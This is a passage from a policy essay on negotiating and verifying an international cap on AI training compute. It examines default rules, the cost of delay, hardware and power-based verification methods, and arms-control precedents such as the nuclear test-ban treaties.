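### How the default rule shapes the cap

The default rule is the hardest procedural choice to treat as neutral, because it is either a limit or the absence of one. To see how much it matters, suppose state A wants a cap of 10^24 FLOP, state B wants 10^27, and both must agree to any decision. Each state measures how far a cap is from its preferred one in factors of ten, and accepts a proposal only if it is at least as close as the default.

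| What applies if they fail to agree | Where they could settle |
|---|---|
| No cap, and they expect runs to reach 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 to 10^27 |
| A cap of 10^25 | Only at 10^25 |
| A cap of 10^22 | 10^24 to 10^26 |

Suppose state A prefers a cap of 10^24 and state B prefers 10^27. Without a default cap, B expects runs of 10^28, only one factor of ten above its preference, so it will reject any cap below 10^26. A is four factors of ten from its preference and will accept almost any cap B offers. With a default of 10^22, A is two factors of ten from its preference and B is five, so B has to make most of the concessions. If the default is 10^25, any change would make one state worse off, and that state would veto it. Parties that choose a default between their preferences have therefore, in effect, chosen the cap.

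Real governments also care about their position relative to rivals, and some would prefer no cap to any cap. A strict default pressures such a government to compromise only if it can't easily leave the agreement. A state facing a default cap of 10^22 might give notice of withdrawal and resume training a few months later.

Under a process-first agreement without a default cap, training is unlimited until the body decides. Everyone lives with that rule in the meantime, including people who think unlimited training endangers them. The parties cannot point to a fair procedure that produced the rule, so it needs a justification as much as a cap does.

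### What deferral does to the five charges

Leaving the number for later does not remove the arbitrariness, since the eventual cap will still separate almost identical training runs. The parties would have a reason to keep to the agreed cap, but no stronger reason than if the original treaty had set it.

Deferring the number only postpones the objection that compute is a poor proxy for danger, unless the body may choose a different measure. The Indian Express opinion article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* suggests that shared evaluation methods could help the two countries agree on a threshold for offensive cyber capabilities. Such a threshold would track the danger more closely than compute does, but it could not stop a training run before it started, so the body would still need something like compute.

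Deferring the number helps most directly with ageing. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap chosen now for use in two years would be nine times too high when it took effect. A body that sets the cap in two years can account for that improvement. Its cap will then age like any other unless the body can revise it, and negotiators can also allow a number in the treaty to be revised.

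Deferring the number shifts complaints of unfairness from the number to the procedure for setting it. A state that would have objected to a cap favouring its rival will object instead to the seats, votes or default that make such a cap likely.

Whether the number lacks authority also depends partly on how the process is designed. States that have a real say in the decision can't easily complain that others imposed it, but those with no seat on the deciding body would have the same complaint as before.

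| Charge | Effect of deferral | What the parties still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Line-drawing | Postpones it | Where to draw the eventual line |
| Poor proxy | Postpones it | Whether the body may use a measure other than compute |
| Ageing | Answers it until the body decides | How the body can revise its cap |
| Unfairness | Moves it to the procedure | Seats, votes and the default rule |
| Lack of authority | Answers it for states with a real say, and moves it to the procedure for others | Who takes part in the decision |

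### The cost of waiting

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol just under 30 months after the Vienna Convention. To see what a similar delay could mean for AI, suppose the largest training run grows by a factor of r each year. After T years it has grown by a factor of r^T. With r = 5 and T = 2.5,

5^2.5 ≈ 56

so if the largest run at the start used 10^26 FLOP, the largest at the end would use about 5.6 × 10^27. It would pass Aguirre's cap of 10^27 after only 17 months. A cap that would have stopped nobody from repeating what they had already done would then require the leading developers to retreat, which is much harder to negotiate.

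The growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. At the lower rate, compute would increase 32-fold over 30 months. At the higher rate, if better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the largest run after 30 months would be equivalent to one about 870 times larger than the original using the original methods.

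There are good reasons to doubt that growth will continue at this rate. The estimate predates the most recent models, and companies no longer publish the compute used to train many of them. Companies can also use new chips to run models rather than to train larger ones. Money and electricity may become harder to get. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article, reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If growth slowed to twofold a year, training runs would be only about six times larger after 30 months. But the prospect of a limit could speed up growth, because developers would want to finish their largest runs before it took effect, particularly if the agreement let them keep existing models.

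Even 30 months may be too short, because it covers only the time between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the signing of the Montreal Protocol. The first Montreal controls took effect in July 1989, more than four years after the convention was signed. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would become nearly a thousand times larger in that time. Over the period between the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, they would grow about 8,000-fold, though limits on money, chips or power would probably stop the growth first.

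Larger runs count against deferral only if they are dangerous. Suppose the largest run at signature uses 10^26 FLOP, and negotiators think the point where training becomes catastrophically dangerous is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^26 and 10^30 on a logarithmic scale. A 56-fold increase before a cap was in place would cover 1.75 of the four factors of ten in that range, so they would put the chance of crossing the danger point at about 44 per cent. Including the threefold yearly improvement in methods, the chance would be nearly three-quarters. A wider range would give lower figures, and nobody has a well-founded range to use. But if negotiators ask for more time because the danger point is uncertain, that uncertainty also makes waiting risky.

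Finke describes the ozone depletion that negotiators faced as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. He would therefore restrict training immediately and defer only the conditions for relaxing the limit.

### Whether delay makes agreement easier

Governments may also change their minds about a limit while they wait. A state that is behind may prefer a later decision if it expects to catch up. The Brussels Times article argues that a slowdown binding the United States and China now would preserve the American lead. China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity capacity much faster, so it could expect better terms later. The leader may also prefer to wait if it expects to extend its lead. At least one of these expectations must be wrong, but if both governments hold them, neither will want to settle now.

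Recent diplomacy partly supports the hope that talks build trust. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the subject as almost theoretical and moved the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. Yet in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

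That agreement did not restrict training, and the dialogue did not continue under the next administration. Sullivan said the Trump team showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. The shock seems to have done more to restart the talks than the earlier process did. Something similar happened with ozone, when scientists reported the losses over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting. A standing body could help governments respond quickly to such an event, but they can't count on an event that alarms them enough to change policy and still leaves time for a treaty.

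Several writers nonetheless recommend starting with talks rather than limits. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that the US and Chinese governments should first build a common understanding of AI's harms and the available countermeasures. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the leaders needed only to create political space by acknowledging the risks.

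In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, proposed that the U.S. and Chinese governments define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing AI development, starting with a narrow definition that they could widen later. A working group with a fixed date for its next meeting would then discuss how to slow development. The definition was a plausible place to start because a post by China's state broadcaster had already called for separating genuine threats from mere technological competition. The think tank argued that the two governments could cooperate without trusting each other, as long as each saw the danger to itself.

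Self-interest may be enough to start talks, but it won't sustain a limit if each side suspects the other of cheating. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made this objection in September, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could not pause because China would not. A working group might reduce this suspicion if it gave each side reliable information about the other's training. If it only exchanged general statements, the parties could end a two-year process knowing little more than they did at the start.

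Supporters of an immediate cap can accept all the benefits of a careful procedure and still deny that it requires waiting. The parties could agree to an imperfect cap and, on the same day, set up the body that will choose its replacement. They would still get the evidence, the votes and the chance to revise, without a period of unlimited growth.

The best reply in defense of a process-first agreement is that governments may not be willing to accept a cap now. The 56-fold increase counts against deferral only if they would otherwise have accepted one, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to. If the only alternative to an agreed procedure is no agreement, runs will grow in the meantime either way, and the procedure at least creates a chance of stopping them. This argument from political feasibility gives a government a reason to sign a process-first agreement, even though the agreement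 is still open to the charge of arbitrariness.

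## What can be observed of a training run

In September 2026 David Sacks objected to a limit on AI because the United States could not verify that China was keeping to it. Whether he was right depends on what inspectors need to find out. They may want to know whether a large computing site exists, whether it is training models or serving them to users, how much compute a training run used, or what the trained model can do. A satellite image can show a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Inspectors could count a run's operations exactly and still not know whether the model can help build a weapon.

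*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. In its scheme, states declare their large computing clusters and how they use them. Verifiers then check that the declarations are accurate, that the declared models comply with the rules, that the known clusters do no undeclared work, and that nobody has an undeclared cluster. A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to get caught. If verifiers had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding an undeclared cluster, they would catch a determined cheat only about 30 per cent of the time.

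### Chips and power at different sizes

Large runs are easier to notice because they need more chips and more electricity. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip.

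| Training run | H100s needed for 30 days | Approximate power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 10 kW | An electric shower |
| 10^23 FLOP | 96 | 0.1 MW | A medium-sized commercial building |
| 10^24 FLOP | 965 | 1 MW | A small data centre |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,650 | 10 MW | A large data centre, of which there were roughly 335 to 1,325 worldwide in 2023 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,500 | 97 MW | xAI's Colossus in Memphis when it opened in 2024 |
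| 10^27 FLOP | 965,000 | 965 MW | The output of a large nuclear reactor |

These figures are rough. Colossus started with about 100,000 H100s, and xAI requested 150 MW of grid power for it, or 1.5 kW per chip. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so about 430 of them could complete the 10^24 FLOP run in a month. A developer that took three months would need a third as many chips of either kind.

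### Finding a large site

A state can collect satellite images without the other side's permission. The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

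Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find ordinary data centres above about 10 MW. The figure comes from a single open-source project, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but if a state deliberately hid a site, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undiscovered. Since a 10 MW site can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, satellite images are much better evidence about runs of 10^27 FLOP than about runs of 10^24.

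Electricity records can narrow the search if the utility cooperates. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which can draw 500 MW. Smaller training runs are harder to distinguish from ordinary businesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The run drew about 150 kW on average, and utilities have millions of commercial customers of roughly that size.

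Investigators can also trace chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only about 3 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a fuller search would leave about a million chips without a known owner, roughly the number of H100s needed for a month-long run of 10^27 FLOP. To carry out such a run, one organisation would have to own and connect nearly all of these chips, probably at sites drawing close to a gigawatt in total. A million is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

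A chip registry would give every new chip an identifier and record its movements from the factory until its destruction. If the parties tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Verifying the whereabouts of the millions of chips already sold would be much harder.

Software could help confirm that a registered chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

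Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance. They still expect that as dangerous models need less compute, the search for undeclared sites will be the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can monitor individual chips whatever the threshold is, but only at sites they have found.

### Training or serving

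Inspectors on site can count the chips, compare serial numbers with a registry and look for rooms missing from the building plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Looking at the chips does not reveal whether they are training a model or answering users' questions, because the same chips can do both.

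A site's power use gives some indication of whether it is training a model. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange their results before starting the next step, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Serving a model doesn't produce this regular pattern, because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a test of whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. The researchers simulated a data centre in which one workload used 90 per cent of the computing power and several small jobs ran in the background. They searched five-minute stretches of the power data for a training cycle. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected it at least 96 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per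 cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so a site that only served models would set off about three false alarms a day unless the verifiers combined readings over a longer period. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data, so their figures may not hold at a real data centre.

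Kimpson and colleagues cite studies from 2026 in which sensors closer to the chips identified training on real hardware, with about 97 per cent accuracy from the current in a chip's power cables and 98 per cent from the chip's own activity readings. Accuracy fell in some cases when the operator disguised the work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of training. It records the current a chip draws during permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. On a single Nvidia H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the test used a model with only 168 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many.

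The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Some other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training without visible signs of trouble.

### How much compute a run used

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate the most compute it could have used. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 10^25 at a realistic speed. The site therefore could not have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in that month. But inspectors cannot tell from the chip count whether any run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, because the chips may have done one large run, dozens of small ones or no training at all.

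Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which works like a financial audit. The operator declares every large job. Verifiers use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total work the chips did, then check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it.

Small errors in this estimate matter at large sites. If verifiers can't explain 5 per cent of a month's work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the unexplained computation is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, but only about 0.5 per cent of Aguirre's.

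Verifiers can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data used between one copy and the next.
2. It gives the verifiers a cryptographic hash of each copy, which is a short code calculated from the file. If the developer later changed the file, the code would no longer match.
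3. The verifiers choose a few intervals at random, load the saved weights and repeat the training on the same data.
4. They compare the result with the next saved copy. Small differences are normal, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

They need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the developer has falsified a fraction f of the intervals and the verifiers check k intervals at random. If repeating a false interval always exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is about

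1 − (1 − f)^k

With 60 checks, the verifiers have a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, but only a 45 per cent chance if the developer falsified 1 per cent.

Repeating a falsely reported interval of training may not always expose the false report. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of training that never took place, and that verifiers would need further tests to detect this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the existing methods are not provably secure and that no system yet works at the scale of a frontier run. Even a perfect check would confirm only the declared run, so verifiers would still need compute accounting to look for undeclared ones.

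Developers also won't want to give their weights and code to a rival government. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work on a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifying state would supply and operate the chips, while the inspected state would control the exits and outside communications, so that little information beyond the verdict could get out.

Verifiers could also compare the declared run with the data that passes through the cluster's network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record this traffic for both sides to check later, but so far it is only a schematic design. According to Baker and colleagues, recording all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

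The most direct approach would be to build the reporting into the chips. The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they offer little protection against an owner trying to falsify the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that would add up to 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, each tracking how much computation the chip may still perform. Together they would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors.

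The bigger problem is security, because the state under inspection has physical possession of the chips and may have manufactured them. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related security features made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

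### What the resulting model can do

Inspectors have to test a model itself to learn what it can do, because measurements of a data centre don't reveal this. Testing only the products that a company sells would miss any models it keeps for internal use.

A developer could allow tests without handing over the weights by using confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data they don't show each other. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The developer would see only the agreed program and its result, so it would also have less opportunity to prepare the model for specific questions.

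The tests themselves are a weaker point. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. Baker and colleagues consider current tests limited, and add that even perfect ones would not help if inspectors didn't know which models existed.

### Methods that work now and methods that need research

Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites as supplements because they are easier to defeat. States would combine several layers because each has different weaknesses. If three layers worked independently and each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 94 per cent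 chance that at least one would expose it.

States could fairly soon start using the verification layers that rely on people. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and any of them might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But nobody knows how many employees would speak up against their own government, and developers may need fewer staff as AI systems do more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

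All six layers are intended for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For instance, 3,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. Baker and colleagues do not claim that their methods would work for much smaller runs, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP may be too low for the methods.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The ratings reflect one researcher's reading of the literature, not the view of an expert panel. The table shows the ratings most relevant to observing a training run.

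| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips and equipment a site contains | Ready now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large site exists, and possibly whether it is training | Ready now for rough detection; needs engineering to identify AI work |
| Trade data and chip registries | Where chips have gone | Trade data ready now; registries need engineering |
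| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training or serving | Ready now if the operator cooperates; otherwise needs engineering |
| Partial recomputation | Whether a declared run took place as described | Needs research |
| Operation counters in chips | How much compute the chips used | Needs research |
| Cryptographic approval by several governments | Whether all of them agreed to a run before it started | Speculative |

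The methods that are ready now mostly show where chips are and whether they are in use. To enforce a FLOP cap, inspectors also need to measure individual runs, and the best methods for that still need research.

Inspectors can verify that chips are switched off much more easily than they can establish what running chips are doing. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitoring known sites than about finding hidden ones. If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, they can require the operator to cut the power and then check that it stays off. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and would rely more on tamper-resistant hardware features once these existed.

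Building reporting into chips would take 18 months to four years of development, plus another four years before the new chips were in widespread use, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That might be too late, because the paper also predicts that governments will lose some of their leverage over chip production between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models on scattered hardware.

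### Runs that are harder to measure

Most of these methods work best when a developer trains a model in one long run at one site. If a run uses several sites, each site has only some of the chips, so satellite images and power data give weaker evidence. To calculate the total compute, verifiers also need records from every operator, possibly in several countries.

Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange too much data. Newer methods need far less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One of these, INTELLECT-1, was trained on about a trillion tokens, which works out at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is far less compute than frontier models use, and it is unclear whether such methods can match runs in a single data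 centre. Distributed training would affect chip registries and whistleblowers less, because they do not depend on finding one large building.

Post-training poses a different problem because it can use so little compute. The limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training corresponds to 96 H100s running for a month, far too few for satellites to detect. A developer may also repeat the process many times, or start from weights that another company published. Inspectors then need to know the model's history as well as its latest computation, and need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one.

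Reinforcement learning also makes training look more like serving, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task. The power studies provide little evidence about such runs. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with a regular cycle of calculation and communication, and Kimpson used conventional fine-tuning. A run that alternates between long periods of generation and short weight updates may not have the rhythm their methods detect.

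If the parties count the attempts a model generates during training towards the limit, verifiers have to separate them from ordinary answers to users, which may be generated on the same chips. Better sensors would not entirely solve this problem.

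## How observability affects each design

The methods that reveal the most about a training run also tend to reveal the most about the site's other work. A government might be willing to prove it is obeying a cap but still refuse inspections, because the same cluster may hold a company's trade secrets or do work for the government's intelligence services. What the parties can observe therefore depends on what they are willing to show each other as well as on their instruments.

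### The cost of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because inspections can leave them open to attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access, but inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

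In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The deal has to meet two conditions. First, the state that could arm must expect to lose by cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the value of success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the monitor finds it or because it succeeds and becomes obvious.

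If λ is 0.2, S is 4 and k is 0.4, the monitor needs a 25 per cent chance of detecting the effort when success is worth 10, and an 87.5 per cent chance when it is worth 20. For a training cap, G is the value of a secret run above the limit. Modest monitoring is enough if the run would produce only a slightly better model, but monitoring has to be nearly perfect if the run could give one state a lasting military advantage. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would be less tempted to cheat, since it would expect the forbidden model to destroy its owner too.

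The second condition is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. More openness makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

The negotiations on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show how a change of inspection method can help. The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and the two countries signed a treaty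 in 1987.

### Computing clusters as a dual-use technology

According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to monitor. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much access inspectors need. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets that access exposes.

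Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space and military rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space launchers, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Nuclear energy is hard to distinguish from a weapons programme, but it is isolated from most other military activity, so states have let inspectors into their reactors. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as cyber weapons and drones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

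A cap on training applies to every large run, whatever the model is for, so inspectors would still have to tell training from other computing, but not military training from civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when governments could not tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have made violations easier to see but deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. A training cap would give up less, because smaller runs would stay legal and so might the use of existing models.

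The cap does not solve the problem of integration. One cluster may serve customers, run scientific simulations and process intelligence data, so inspectors who measure its work could learn about all three. Vaynman and Volpe's cases give no direct evidence on how states would handle that risk, because they exclude components such as microprocessors.

Governments could make inspection safer by confining large training runs to dedicated sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar division, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but much less access to military bases. For AI, a large military cluster outside the inspected area would be a serious loophole, because it could carry out a forbidden run. Secret work would have to stay in clusters too small for that, or inspectors would need a way to monitor the military sites too.

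### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies these ideas to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and prohibit undeclared runs above that threshold. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and could request access to a site. The threshold only triggers reporting, since declared runs of any size could go ahead. Daley chose this design because two rivals might both want warning of each other's progress even if neither wanted a limit. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no such interest.

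The monitoring could still disclose how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of bare totals might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A state that fears this will release less data. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other side asks for more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

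He describes a plausible mechanism but gives no case in which improved monitoring prevented an agreement. Some Cold War evidence suggests the opposite. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible, because neither side needed access to the other's territory. The effect probably depends on the type of improvement. Better satellites reduce what a state has to ask the other side to share, whereas better analysis of shared data makes sharing it more dangerous. An instrument that reveals only the answer to one question, like the missile sensor, avoids most of that danger.

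Daley also wants monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole agreement could reduce leakage against a hostile state.

### Three inspections or seven

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Seismometers could pick up underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union regarded more than a few visits as spying. In August 1960 it offered three a year, compared with the 20 the United States suggested, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961.

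After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev returned to the idea of inspections. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, in conversations held without an interpreter. The United States reduced its demand to seven in February 1963, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

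Daley presents both numbers as political judgements rather than the work of technical experts. The American documents support him, though the negotiations did draw on technical work. On 6 February 1963, William Foster, head of the US disarmament agency, estimated that 40 or 50 suspicious tremors a year would remain unidentified, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. He thought other information might explain as many as half of them.

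Suppose 25 suspicious tremors remained and three of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, seven visits would have a 65 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and three visits would have a 33 per cent chance. In practice, inspectors would have had a better chance because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites. Seismologists could help estimate these chances, but they could not tell a government whether a one-in-three risk of exposure was enough to deter the Soviet Union.

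The argument over the number of inspections also drew attention away from how they would work. Foster warned Soviet negotiators that a quota would be futile if other rules could block the visits (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). A month later Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, complained that the United States had no clear position on many of these rules (*Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*). Three visits to sites the inspectors chose might have been more useful than seven that the host could obstruct, so the two governments were bargaining over the number of visits without having agreed on the rules that would determine how useful each visit was.

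In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three on-site inspections. Within days the negotiators agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need on-site inspections, but they left out underground tests. The treaty entered into force in October and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers continued to develop nuclear weapons by testing underground.

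That line had borderline cases too. The treaty also forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, and debris from some American and Soviet tests did cross those borders. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, published documents on how the two governments avoided publicly criticizing each other over these possible breaches.

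### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit for underground nuclear tests long before they agreed on how to measure the tests' yields. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries could have detected violations of a much lower limit. Even in 1963, the United States maintained that only underground tests below about five kilotons could be concealed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

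Measuring a test is harder than detecting it. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of the tremor, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constants depend on the local rock. For the American test site in Nevada, commonly used values are 3.92 for a and 0.81 for b. For the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, they are 4.45 and 0.75. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would therefore register a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet tremor would estimate about 470 kilotons and report a lawful test as about three times the limit.

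The negotiators had anticipated this difficulty, so the treaty provided for an exchange of geological data and calibration tests. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, and the United States delayed ratification while it doubted it could verify the limit. Both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the measurements were consistent with compliance.

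In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later they signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of large tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The treaty's numerical limit had some value before then, since both governments appear to have largely kept to it. But neither government could prove whether the US accusations of Soviet violations were true.

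### Error margins and borderline readings

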